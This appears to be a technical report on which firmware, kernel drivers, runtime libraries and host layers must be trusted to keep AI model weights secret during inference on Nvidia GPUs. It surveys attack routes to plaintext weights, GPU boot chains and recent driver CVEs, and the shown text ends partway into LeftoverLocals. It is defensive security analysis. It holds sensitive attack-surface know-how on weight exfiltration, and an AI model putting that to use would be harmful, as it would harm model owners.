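# The firmware, drivers and host software that must be trusted to protect AI model weights during inference

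## Where readable weights sit on an inference node, and what must be trusted

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, which take up a terabyte or more. During inference, a server answers a request by running the user's text through a long series of multiplications with the weights. Such a server, called an inference node, is a fairly ordinary computer with a CPU, main memory and an operating system, but it also has accelerators, which are chips specialised for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium.

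Anyone who copies the weights file can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things a thief would need: computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the thief might infer from the weights. Encryption protects the file on disk and on the network, but not while the weights are in use.

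### Why the accelerator needs plaintext

During inference, the weights have to be in plaintext, meaning readable form, when the chip does arithmetic on them. Homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques, allows computation on data without decrypting it, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rules it out as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

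Weights stay readable in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how a service copies them at startup from main memory into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the accelerator, and leaves them there until it shuts down. Each pass through the model reads the weights without changing them. Common serving software also stores them in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order, so a thief with a raw dump of the memory can work out layers and shapes without a memory map. Encrypting HBM would delay every read, and Jain, Go and Mahajan consider that delay prohibitive. Even Nvidia's confidential mode, which encrypts traffic to and from the GPU, leaves plaintext in HBM, protected by access controls.

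### Trusted and trustworthy

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a protection is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or compromise could break the protection. Firmware here means software that runs on the small control processors inside a device rather than on the server's main CPU.

A component is trusted if it could break the protection of the weights, whether or not anyone has checked it, and trustworthy if it is unlikely to. Everyone who serves a model on an Nvidia GPU therefore trusts Nvidia's closed firmware, though outsiders have limited means of judging whether it is trustworthy. Better evidence about a component is useful, but owners can shrink the set of components they must trust only by removing some component's ability to break the protection.

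A trusted base is also defined for one protection against one kind of attacker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's confidential mode, leaves denial of service out of its threat model because the person who runs a server can always switch it off. The protection at issue here is secrecy, so a component that can stop the service but cannot reveal the weights is outside the trusted base.

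### The path of one weight file

In a common arrangement, a model owner rents a virtual machine from a cloud company. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into virtual machines, gives the rented machine direct control of whole accelerators (passthrough). The operating system inside the virtual machine is called the guest, and the one that runs the physical server is called the host.

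The file starts as ciphertext in the cloud's storage service. Storage software and its administrators can copy, delete or swap it, but they cannot read it as long as the key is somewhere else. The owner can detect a swap with hashes and signatures. A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short value. Changing one bit of the file changes the value, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. Anyone who got the right value from a reliable source can check the file against it. A digital signature also lets people check who signed the file. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Neither technique hides the file's contents. Both are more useful for software than for weights, since the same checks can determine which firmware an accelerator runs.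 RAND also recommended keeping a hashed, read-only "gold image" of all software that affects the security of the weights, and often comparing the running copies with it.

Cloud customers usually keep keys in a key management service, which never releases its master key. The weights are encrypted with a separate data key, which is stored in a wrapped form that only the master key can open. The serving program (the software that loads the model and answers requests) sends the wrapped key to the service, which returns a usable one if the access policy allows it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack on AWS in which an intruder takes over the owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key policy and decrypts the weights without touching an inference node. A stricter policy releases the key only to a machine that presents an attestation, a signed report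 of the software it started with, but anyone who can edit the policy can delete that condition. The trusted base therefore includes the key service and everyone with power over its policy, even though neither is on the node.

The serving program uses the usable key to decrypt the file into main memory, making the weights readable on the node for the first time. The serving program and every library in its process can read them. So can the guest's kernel, the privileged core of its operating system, because it controls the memory of every process. The hypervisor and the host can also read them unless the owner uses a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep the hypervisor and host from reading it. Some programs save the decrypted file to local disk to speed up the next restart. This creates another readable copy, and RAND's list of 38 attack vectors includes less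 secure extra copies.

To move the weights onto the accelerator, the serving program calls a runtime library, such as CUDA for Nvidia chips or ROCm for AMD's. The library works with the kernel driver, the part of the kernel that controls the device, to tell the accelerator which addresses to copy. The accelerator then fetches the data itself over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, without the CPU handling each byte. This direct memory access (DMA) is fast, but a device with unrestricted DMA can read anything in main memory. The IOMMU, a hardware unit between the devices and main memory, prevents this by translating the addresses a device uses and blocking any that its tables do not allow. The kernel or hypervisor writes those tables, so the IOMMU does not protect against a rogue hypervisor.

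A compromised host operating system can also use DMA to copy plaintext weights out of the chip's own memory. *Tessera* (2026), a design for small accelerators outside data centres, aims to block this attack with a rule in the SMMU, Arm's version of the IOMMU, that allows only the accelerator's own DMA traffic to reach that memory range.

When the weights cross the PCIe bus, the driver and the library choose their destination. A tampered driver could send a second copy elsewhere while the service kept answering requests as usual. Outside confidential mode, the weights also cross the bus unencrypted. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, in which an eavesdropper on the bus reconstructed a neural network without loss from the traffic alone.

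Once loaded, the weights are in accelerator memory, which the accelerator's firmware controls. *FAARM* (2025), which deals with Arm's Mali GPUs, describes an attacker with kernel privileges who loads malicious firmware through the ordinary driver interface and extracts protected memory at more than 40 megabytes a second. At that rate, extracting a terabyte would take about seven hours. This is only a rough indication of scale, because Mali chips hold far less than a terabyte and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs check their firmware's signature before running it. The runtime library can copy weights from the accelerator back to main memory without any exploit, because such copying is one of its normal functions.

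Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that a shared accelerator may expose remnants of one customer's data to the next if its memory is not properly cleared after a job ends.

### The layers of the node

| Layer | What it does | Route to readable weights | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware | Starts the chip, manages its memory and its work | Can read accelerator memory | Chip vendor, which writes and signs it |
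| Kernel driver | Controls the accelerator for the operating system | Can order copies in either direction and read main memory | Vendor writes it, model owner installs it |
| Runtime library | Loads data and starts work for the serving program | Runs inside the serving program, with the same access | Vendor writes it, model owner installs it |
| Serving program | Decrypts weights, takes requests, returns answers | Has both the key and the plaintext | Model owner |
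| Guest or host operating system | Manages memory, processes and devices | Guest: can read every process. Host: can read the virtual machine's memory unless the CPU encrypts it | Guest: model owner. Host: cloud company |
| Hypervisor | Divides the server, assigns accelerators | Can read the virtual machine's memory unless the CPU encrypts it; writes IOMMU tables | Cloud company |
| Management controller | Small separate computer on the motherboard for remote administration | Indirect: can change boot settings and install firmware | Server maker writes it, cloud company operates it |
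| CPU firmware | Starts the server and runs with more privilege than the operating system | Can read main memory or alter what boots; in confidential machines, part of it enforces the isolation | CPU and server makers |

The components in the last two rows are easy to overlook because weights don't have to pass through them. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware integrity among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Firmware sits below the operating system, where many security tools cannot inspect it, and malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk.

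### Four adversaries

How much of the table an owner has to trust depends on who is trying to get in.

Another customer of the same cloud starts with their own virtual machine and no rights over anyone else's. The hypervisor, the IOMMU tables and the CPU firmware keep that customer away from the weights. If two customers share an accelerator, the driver and firmware that divide it do so as well. Jain and colleagues add that a customer whose GPU is on the same NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, may be able to reach the memory of neighbouring GPUs. Their defence shuffles the weights in memory so that a raw dump makes no sense. They concede that an attacker who controls the host operating system, the hypervisor or the firmware can defeat it, so those layers must still be trusted.

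An intruder in the serving program is in some ways the worst case. This attacker has exploited a bug in the request-handling code or slipped in a malicious library, and now runs inside the process that holds the plaintext weights. Hypervisors and memory encryption protect against outsiders, so they don't stop this attacker. Gu and colleagues make the same point about confidential mode, where a breach of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The trusted base against this attacker is the serving program, its libraries and the guest operating system.

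After a breach, the remaining defense is to stop the weights from leaving. RAND proposed hardware limits on the total output of any protected setup that contains weights, and gave 5 percent of the weights' size per year as an example. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 250 words of plain text, shared among all users. This is too little for a busy commercial service. RAND said the right threshold needs more research.

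The host administrator may be an employee of the cloud company or someone who has stolen an employee's access. Gu and colleagues assume that this person controls the boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor and management controller, can watch and alter traffic to the GPU, and can reflash the GPU's firmware or move the GPU to another virtual machine. On an ordinary node, nothing in the table stops such an attacker, so the trusted base includes every layer and the administrators. Confidential computing is designed for this case. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes virtual machines whose memory is encrypted with keys the host never has, with encrypted links to the GPU and between GPUs. The owner of the weights must still trust the CPU, the accelerator, the firmware of both, and everything inside the virtual machine. Confidential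 computing usually doesn't promise protection against physical attacks. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of AI models to outsiders, assumes an adversary who controls the whole host machine but excludes tampering with memory buses and swapping GPUs.

The owner of the weights must also trust the chip vendor, which writes the accelerator's firmware, holds the key that signs it, and makes the hardware that produces attestations. If the vendor turned hostile, a government compelled it, or a thief took its signing key, the node could pass every check while running code that leaks the weights. No setting on the node removes the need to trust the vendor. The owner can only choose a different vendor or look for ways to let outsiders inspect what the vendor ships. A cloud company that rents out chips of its own design is both vendor and host administrator, so the owner has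 fewer parties to trust but loses a check that one might have had on the other.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale usually used to describe these threats. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. SL2 covers most opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the few most capable institutions. The report calls for encrypting stored weights from SL1, but for hardware protection of weights in use, through confidential computing, only from SL4. The protected environment must resist physical attack, the decryption key must never leave it, and it must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's responses. RAND noted at the time that confidential computing on GPUs was still nascent and did not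 protect against physical attacks, and it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

RAND has since changed its position, and now says in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that operators can build SL5 inference facilities with proven technology. Its design relies on strict partitioning, data diodes (hardware that lets data flow in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software, and RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Separately, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first revision of an SL5 standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to research know-how, some of which can leak in a short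 conversation.

According to Jain and colleagues, most inference in 2026 still runs without confidential computing, partly because it adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times.

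## The firmware that runs inside an Nvidia GPU

A data-centre GPU contains many small processors besides the units that multiply weights. They start the chip, allocate its memory and carry out the kernel driver's requests. According to the abstract of a 2025 DEF CON talk by Nvidia engineers, *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?*, each chipset has 10 to 40 of these processors, and Nvidia passed a billion shipped in 2024. They use RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, which has been replacing Falcon, Nvidia's older in-house design, since 2016.

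Nvidia publishes little about the firmware on these processors. Much of the public account comes from Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, a GPU from the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source kernel drivers, loaded modified libraries to record what the closed-source CUDA software was doing, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. They could see what went into and came out of the GPU, but not what the firmware did in between, so parts of their account are inferred.

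### What the control processors can do to memory

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) runs first. It starts as soon as the GPU gets power, without help from the server's CPU, using a boot ROM, which is code that Nvidia fixes in the silicon at manufacture. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as the GPU's internal root of trust, meaning the component where the chip's chain of checks starts. The FSP decides which firmware may run next. It also gives access to device settings called knobs, including those for confidential computing, NVLink and sharing the GPU among virtual machines. Each knob has an active value and a stored value that applies from the next start. A compromised FSP could start firmware of the attacker's choosing, so it would put the weights at risk even if it could not read them itself while a model is running.

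The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip once it is running, and the kernel driver is the only software on the server that talks to it. The GSP can copy data in either direction between GPU memory and main memory. In confidential mode the driver cannot reach the GPU's protected memory directly, so it sends a request with a source, a destination and a size to the GSP, which then copies the data. Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one confidential virtual machine, 453 of them reads from GPU memory. The transfers they timed were between 8 and 4,096 bytes, so they appear to be housekeeping rather than movement of weights. Still, an attacker trying to steal weights would want the GSP to read out GPU memory on request, which it already does in normal operation.

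SEC2, the security processor, can decrypt data and check its integrity but cannot encrypt. In confidential mode, it brings some of the incoming data into protected memory and wipes memory pages that the driver frees. It can also trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and clears the memory before anything on the PCIe bus can access it. The owner of model weights on a rented GPU therefore depends on SEC2 to remove leftover weights in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, the driver uses a copy engine to wipe freed pages.

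The copy engines move data in bulk, and weights normally enter GPU memory through them. An application can send them work through the CUDA library without kernel approval for each copy. The GPU's page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical memory, limit what memory these copies can access. The driver uses copy engines to write page-table entries, so software that controls the driver can change those limits. In confidential mode, the engines encrypt data that leaves protected memory.

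Public sources disagree about which processor produces the GPU's attestation report. Gu and colleagues point out that Nvidia named the FSP in a 2023 talk but SEC2 in its patents. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum about how SEC2 relates to the chip's root of trust, a reply that Gu and colleagues attribute to an Nvidia engineer instead places the signing in a separate partition of the GSP's firmware. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between FSP and SEC2 irrelevant to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. The choice of processor does not change whom an owner has to trust, but it can affect how likely the signing is to be compromised, because a signing routine that shares a processor with a large and busy program is exposed to attacks through that program.

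### How a Hopper GPU starts

On some boards, a separate chip starts before the FSP. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736. According to the forum reply, this chip controls updates to the board's flash memory, then checks and loads the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware again. An attacker who found a flaw in one check would still have to get past the other, but boards without the extra chip have only the boot ROM's check.

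The kernel driver joins in once the FSP is up. In an ordinary passthrough arrangement this is the driver inside the model owner's virtual machine. Nova, a new open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, checks a status register every 10 milliseconds and gives up after five seconds, as NVIDIA (2026) wrote it in the source code. The rest of the sequence, as Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from Nvidia's existing driver, goes like this:

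1. The driver unpacks two signed images, the first-stage GSP-FMC and the resource manager GSP-RM, and puts them in ordinary main memory. It also works out how much GPU memory the firmware will need and writes the sizes into a data structure.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message that contains the address of GSP-FMC, a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies GSP-FMC out of main memory, verifies the signature and lets the image run.
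4. GSP-FMC reads the sizes, reserves GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it and verifies that image too.
5. GSP-FMC points the GSP at the first instruction of GSP-RM, which then opens its message channel to the driver.

According to the forum reply, SEC2 comes last in the chain, after the GSP. Gu and colleagues could not observe how the GSP starts SEC2, because the handover happens entirely inside the chip.

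In steps 3 and 4, the FSP and GSP-FMC copy the image first and then check the copy, so the host gains nothing by swapping the original. If they checked the image before copying it, a hostile host could swap it after the check passed, because the host can change main memory on an ordinary node. *FAARM* lists this kind of swap among the vulnerabilities in how Arm's Mali GPUs load their firmware.

Checking a signature against a public key that arrives in the same message proves little by itself, since an attacker could send their own key and a matching signature. The FSP must also compare the key with something it already holds. The kernel documentation doesn't mention this comparison and describes only a check of the signature against the key and hash provided. The section on signing keys discusses who holds the matching secret key.

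Signatures also can't cover everything the driver sends. Nvidia can sign the two images in advance, but the driver calculates the memory sizes and start-up parameters at run time. If the firmware doesn't check those values adequately, it could write outside the intended memory, which is a well-known way for an attacker to take over a program even when its code is genuine.

Different people control updates to different parts of the GPU's firmware. GSP-FMC and GSP-RM come with the driver package, so a model owner who installs a newer driver in the virtual machine gets newer GSP firmware. The FSP's firmware is on the board, and on a rented server the cloud company would normally update it. If Nvidia fixes a flaw in that firmware, the model owner has to wait for the cloud company to install the fix.

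### Blackwell and the two accounts of its boot path

Before Hopper, the chain started with SEC2. On the Ampere generation, SEC2's boot ROM checked a loader called Booter, which ran on SEC2 and then checked GSP-RM. The driver had to extract code from the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware, stored on the board) and manage both processors through several stages. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes one of those stages, which verified firmware after a reset before loading it onto the GPU's other microcontrollers. Hopper replaced most of this with the single exchange between the driver and the FSP.

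Accounts conflict on whether SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. Gu and colleagues read Nvidia's kernel driver and concluded that from Blackwell on, SEC2 can also do so, much as the FSP does. They took this as a sign that Nvidia is concentrating early-stage trust in SEC2. The kernel's Nova documentation groups Blackwell with Hopper and excludes SEC2 from the boot path of both, as does Nvidia's own comment in the Nova source. The patch *integrate FSP boot path into boot()*, by Nvidia engineer Hubbard (2026), makes the driver choose between SEC2 and FSP boot routes by GPU generation, with Hopper and Blackwell using the FSP route. A later patch by Hubbard records that Hopper uses version 1 of the FSP handshake and Blackwell uses version 2.

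A 2026 support thread, *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, suggests how both accounts can be true. The owner of a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU, posted the driver's error log. The function that failed was preparing SEC2 to boot the GSP, and its name ends in GB20B, apparently the code for that machine's GPU. The GPU shares memory with the CPU, and according to a comment in Nova's source, systems without separate video memory still need extra work. Nvidia's established driver therefore has code to boot the GSP through SEC2 on at least one Blackwell chip, which fits the statement by Gu and colleagues that the GSP "can also be initialized" this way. The kernel code for data-centre Blackwells gives little support to their further idea of a general move of trust into SEC2.

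| GPU | Start-up chain for the GSP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | SEC2 boot ROM, Booter on SEC2, GSP-RM | Linux kernel documentation |
| Hopper | FSP, GSP-FMC, GSP-RM | Linux kernel documentation; Gu and colleagues |
| Blackwell, separate GPU | FSP, GSP-FMC, GSP-RM, with a newer handshake | Linux kernel documentation; Hubbard |
| Blackwell in the DGX Spark | Through SEC2 | Function named in a driver's error log |

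The kernel documentation carries a warning that its contents may change, and Nova is new, so the table could soon be out of date. "No SEC2" refers only to booting. Hopper still has SEC2, and Gu and colleagues observed the drivers sending work to it there.

### GSP-RM and its command interface

GSP-RM is the largest piece of firmware that the driver hands to the GPU, and probably the most important for protecting weights. It initialises the GPU and manages its resources, including memory. Much of this code was part of the kernel driver until Nvidia moved it onto the GPU. In 2022, Nvidia released open-source kernel modules that work only with GPUs whose GSP has taken over this job. The technical blog threedots.ovh pointed out at the time that the move also let Nvidia open the code in the host's kernel without opening the part it had moved. GSP-RM is a closed binary of tens of megabytes with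 its symbols (the names of its functions) stripped out, and several GPU generations share most of its executable code.

Anyone can read the Nvidia driver that runs in the Linux kernel. However, the driver often just sends a message to the GSP and waits, and the code that handles the message is in the GSP's firmware binary.

The driver makes requests to the GSP by remote procedure call. It sends a message naming a command and its parameters, and the GSP runs the command and sends back a result. The messages pass through a region of main memory that both sides can access, with one queue for commands from the driver and another for results and events from the GSP. A table at the start of the region lists the physical addresses of all its pages, and the driver gives the GSP the table's location at start-up. In confidential mode, the two sides encrypt the message contents.

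Gu and colleagues intercepted every such call in their set-up. Each command appears on the channel only as a number, so they translated the log using the encodings of 1,588 command types extracted from Nvidia's software development kit. The translation gives the commands' names and parameters, but not the code that carries them out. The number of command types still gives a rough idea of how much there is to attack, because each type needs some code in GSP-RM that reads parameters from outside, and any of that code could contain a mistake.

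An intruder normally needs control of the virtual machine's kernel to send arbitrary commands, since applications go through the driver. That intruder can already read the weights in main memory as they load, but taking over GSP-RM would give them more, such as access to other customers' data if several share the GPU. TechSpot's *Nvidia projected to ship roughly a billion RISC-V cores in its products* mentions sharing a GPU among remote cloud users as one of the jobs the GSP supports. The driver reloads GSP-RM when it restarts the GPU, so a takeover of the running firmware should not survive a full reset unless the intruder also changed what is stored on the board.

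### What the operating system can see

An administrator who suspects a kernel driver can hash its files, log its calls or compare its memory with a clean copy. These methods can't inspect GSP-RM while it is running, because it runs on another processor, from memory that the CPU's operating system doesn't manage. Hashing the image on disk shows which version the driver supplied, and the signature check stops anyone from substituting another, but neither would detect an attacker who later exploited a bug in the genuine firmware.

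The kernel driver receives replies from the GPU's firmware. In Nova's source, the FSP's reply to the start-up message contains a task number, the type of command it refers to, and an error code, and the driver continues if the error code is zero. If compromised firmware copied out weights but still answered every request correctly, the driver's logs would look normal. Reading the GPU's control registers wouldn't help much either, because Nvidia has not published what most of them mean.

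Even an ordinary fault is hard to diagnose from outside. The DGX Spark owner's GPU stopped responding during a large language-model job and never started again after a forced power-off. The operating system still listed the device on the PCIe bus and loaded its drivers, but it could report nothing about the firmware except that SEC2's secure boot step had timed out. Nvidia's support staff first suspected a driver or setup problem and asked for a diagnostic test, but the computer's own secure boot, which lets it run only signed code, rejected the diagnostic driver. Turning secure boot off required a working screen, which the machine no longer had. Nvidia eventually approved a replacement. The thread contains no sign of an attack, but the owner could not have ruled one out from the information in it.

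The GSP also reads commands from main memory and writes its results there by DMA, and the kernel driver acts on those results. A compromised GSP could attack the operating system by sending malformed replies or by writing to memory it shouldn't access. The IOMMU limits such writes if its tables expose only the pages the GPU needs. Moving code from the kernel to the GPU takes it out of the CPU's most privileged software, but owners still have to trust that code and have fewer ways to monitor it.

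### Published flaws

Some flaws have appeared as CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. These entries usually list the component, the access an attacker needs and the worst outcome, but they give little detail about the cause.

In March 2025 Nvidia published a bulletin on two flaws in Hopper systems with eight GPUs. The first, CVE-2024-0141, is in the GPU's VBIOS. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025), a user with administrative rights could put the GPU out of service by writing to a register that the firmware should have protected. This flaw doesn't by itself threaten the secrecy of weights, but it shows that firmware with a valid signature allowed a write it should have blocked. The second, CVE-2024-0114, is in the GPU board's management controller and could lead to code execution. Cybersecurity Help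 rates both flaws low, while Nvidia rates the bulletin high. An attacker needs extensive access to begin with, so a low rating is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers. When a model owner rents servers, however, someone at the cloud company may already have that access.

The DGX Spark had a worse flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-33187 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a fault in a component called SROOT that let an attacker with privileged access reach protected areas of the chip. Possible consequences include running code, reading information and altering data. This kind of flaw would matter most for weights, because it gives a privileged intruder access to areas the hardware was supposed to protect. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10, and Nvidia has released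 an update. The NVD entry names only the DGX Spark and doesn't explain what SROOT is, so an outsider can't tell whether data-centre Blackwell chips use any of the same code.

A lack of entries for a component like GSP-RM would be weak evidence that it is sound, because researchers find fewer bugs in code they can't read and vendors may fix a problem without publishing an entry.

### What Nvidia has proved about its firmware

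Nvidia has also tried to remove some classes of flaw by mathematical proof, using SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language. Programmers write contracts into the code that state what must be true before and after each routine runs, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies them for every possible input, not only the ones tested.

AdaCore's *NVIDIA*, a customer case study from the company that sells the SPARK tools, describes how Nvidia began using the SPARK language. In late 2018 a small Nvidia team set out to rewrite two C firmware programs in SPARK, and within three months it had rewritten nearly all of both. One was the root of trust for code on several other security processors, and the other resized protected memory regions. Nvidia had five developers trained in SPARK when the trial ended and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022. By then it was using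 SPARK for checks on the overall GPU firmware image, parts of its boot ROMs, secure monitor firmware, and components of an isolation kernel (a very small operating system that keeps programs on one processor apart).

Most of these proofs establish the absence of run-time errors, such as numeric overflows and writes past the end of a buffer. Such errors are behind a large share of firmware takeovers, and James Xu, a security manager at Nvidia, estimated that about 70 percent of common CVEs can't occur in SPARK. But a program free of run-time errors can still do the wrong thing. For example, a boot loader could check a signature and then ignore the result. Ruling that out takes a functional proof, which shows that the code matches a specification of what it should do. Cameron Buschardt, who designs the embedded operating system, wanted functional proofs for its critical parts. The case study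 also credits Nvidia with proving that its root-of-trust applications conform to their specifications, but it doesn't publish those specifications, so outsiders can't judge whether they require the right things.

The SPARK proofs cover selected modules. AdaCore describes the usual targets as smaller code bases, and its list does not mention GSP-RM, a large, older code base. In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Marko Mitic of Nvidia explains that when proved code calls ordinary C, SPARK can prove that the call starts under the right conditions, but engineers still have to test what the C code does. A chain of trust that starts with proved code and ends with an unproved resource manager protects better against forged firmware than against bugs in genuine firmware.

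Nvidia has also had its own hackers attack the proved firmware. At the DEF CON conference in 2021, Adam Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov described decompiling firmware written in SPARK to look for a way in. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) reports that they found a vulnerability in the RISC-V specification itself and exploited it by glitching the chip, which means disturbing the hardware at a chosen moment. Moy, who works on SPARK at AdaCore, takes this as a credit to the language, since the attackers had to look beyond the software. That's a fair reading, although the attackers still got in. Moy also lists things the SPARK prover doesn't check, such as whether a program runs out of memory or meets its timing limits.

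The isolation kernel may limit the harm from bugs in code that nobody has formally verified. RISC-V International, the body behind the instruction set, compares it to a very basic hypervisor, which divides the firmware into partitions that engineers can verify separately. The forum reply mentions two such partitions on the GSP, one for handling attestation messages and one for signing them. If the separation holds, a bug in the resource manager would not expose the key that signs attestation reports. The separation would protect the weights less, because the resource manager itself manages GPU memory.

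## Kernel drivers, runtime libraries and container tools on the host

A GPU's firmware acts on requests from the kernel driver, which acts on requests from every program that uses the GPU. Those programs may belong to different users or different cloud customers. The driver is mostly responsible for keeping them apart, because the GPU enforces whatever boundaries the driver has set up. Anyone who serves a model on a machine that also runs other people's programs therefore depends on the driver to keep those programs from accessing the weights.

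### From a library call to a page of GPU memory

A serving program starts by requesting a large block of GPU memory. On an Nvidia machine, it does this by calling a function in the CUDA library, which runs inside the program's process and has no special privileges. The library can't change the GPU's settings itself, so it has to go through the kernel driver.

Linux presents hardware to programs as special files in the /dev directory. Nvidia's driver creates one such file for each GPU and a few more for requests that concern the driver as a whole. The CUDA library opens these files and sends numbered requests through them, each with a block of parameters. By default, every user account on the machine can open the files, so an attacker with an unprivileged account can usually send requests to the driver.

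The driver copies the parameters into kernel memory before it checks them, so that the program can't change them after the check. It then has to confirm that the sizes and addresses are valid and that the caller is allowed to use the objects in the request. Programs refer to GPU objects, such as a block of memory, by a number called a handle. A program can send the handle of another program's object, so the driver has to look up the owner every time.

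If the request passes, the driver chooses free pages of GPU memory and records them in the GPU's page tables. On recent GPUs, the GSP's firmware does part of this work. Each program normally has its own page tables, so the same address leads to different memory in different programs. Large allocations typically use two-megabyte pages, and an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has about 40,000 of them. If an entry mistakenly points to another program's page, the GPU raises no error and gives the program access to those two megabytes of data.

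The serving program has decrypted the weights in main memory and can now load them onto the GPU. The driver pins the memory that the GPU will read from, so the operating system can't move it during the transfer, and gives the GPU DMA access to it. The library then writes a list of copy commands and notifies the GPU by writing to a "doorbell", a GPU register that the driver has made directly accessible to the program. A copy engine on the GPU then carries out the commands.

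The kernel doesn't approve each copy, so the driver makes its checks only when it sets up the memory, and any mistake then affects every later copy. A log of requests to the kernel would also omit most of what a program does with the GPU. If an intruder in the serving program copied the weights back to main memory, the log could look much like normal operation.

When a program frees its memory or crashes, the driver removes the page-table entries and makes the GPU discard any cached copies of them. It also has the old data overwritten, or "scrubbed", before another program gets the pages. The driver has to do this itself because the program may have crashed or be hostile.

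Scrubbing only covers memory returned to the driver. PyTorch, the library most AI developers use to build models, keeps freed GPU memory for reuse within the same process and doesn't clear it. A server that swaps one model for another without restarting can leave parts of the old weights in memory, where other code in that process could read them until new data overwrites them.

### What a missing check exposes

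If the driver doesn't check who owns a handle, a program could use a handle to another program's memory, have the driver map that memory into the program's own page tables, and copy out the weights with ordinary commands. The attacker wouldn't need control of the operating system.

A missing size check can be worse, because the driver may then write past the end of a buffer in kernel memory. Attackers use such errors to change the kernel's record of their process's permissions. Once they control the kernel, they can read the decrypted weights in main memory.

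Nvidia fixed several flaws of these general types in 2026. Secualive's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), an entry in a Japanese vulnerability database, describes a fault in the driver's kernel layer that could give a user improper access to GPU resources. Secualive attributes the fault to a missing check on the caller and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. The attack is simple and requires only a local account with low privileges. GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists several affected driver branches, including some for Tesla, Nvidia's label for its data-centre GPUs.

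The most severe of the 14 flaws fixed in a May 2026 Nvidia GPU driver update was CVE-2026-24187, which TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists with a severity score of 8.8. It was a use-after-free flaw, in which the driver kept using memory after releasing it. If an attacker places their own data in that memory, the driver may treat the data as its own, which could let the attacker run code and gain higher privileges.

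Timing can also defeat a check. MITRE's catalogue entry *CVE-2026-24198* describes another flaw in the Linux driver, a race condition in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. An advanced attacker could use it to leak sensitive memory, though MITRE expects the exposure to be limited.

On 7 December 2026 Nvidia published a bulletin on CVE-2026-65152, a flaw in its Linux kernel driver. *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026) summarises the flaw as an incorrect permission check that could let a local attacker without administrator rights change memory shared with the host that should be read-only. Possible results include running code, gaining privileges and leaking information. Nvidia fixed the flaw in driver versions 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04.

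Nvidia scored this flaw at 8.8 too. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that needs local access can reach 8.8 only if its effects spread beyond the component that contains it. The score and the short description's mention of a host both suggest that an attacker in a container or some other confined environment could affect the machine outside.

It is unclear from these descriptions whether an attacker could use any of the flaws to read another program's GPU memory. "Information disclosure" might mean a few bytes of kernel data or a whole model. The four flaws are a small sample, since Nvidia disclosed 98 in its display driver on a single day in September 2026, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026).

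### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits published a GPU flaw that Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaif called LeftoverLocals. The name refers to local memory, a small and very fast working area on the GPU chip, separate from the main GPU memory. On the affected GPUs, nothing cleared local memory between programs, so a program could read whatever the previous one had left there, even if the two belonged to different users.

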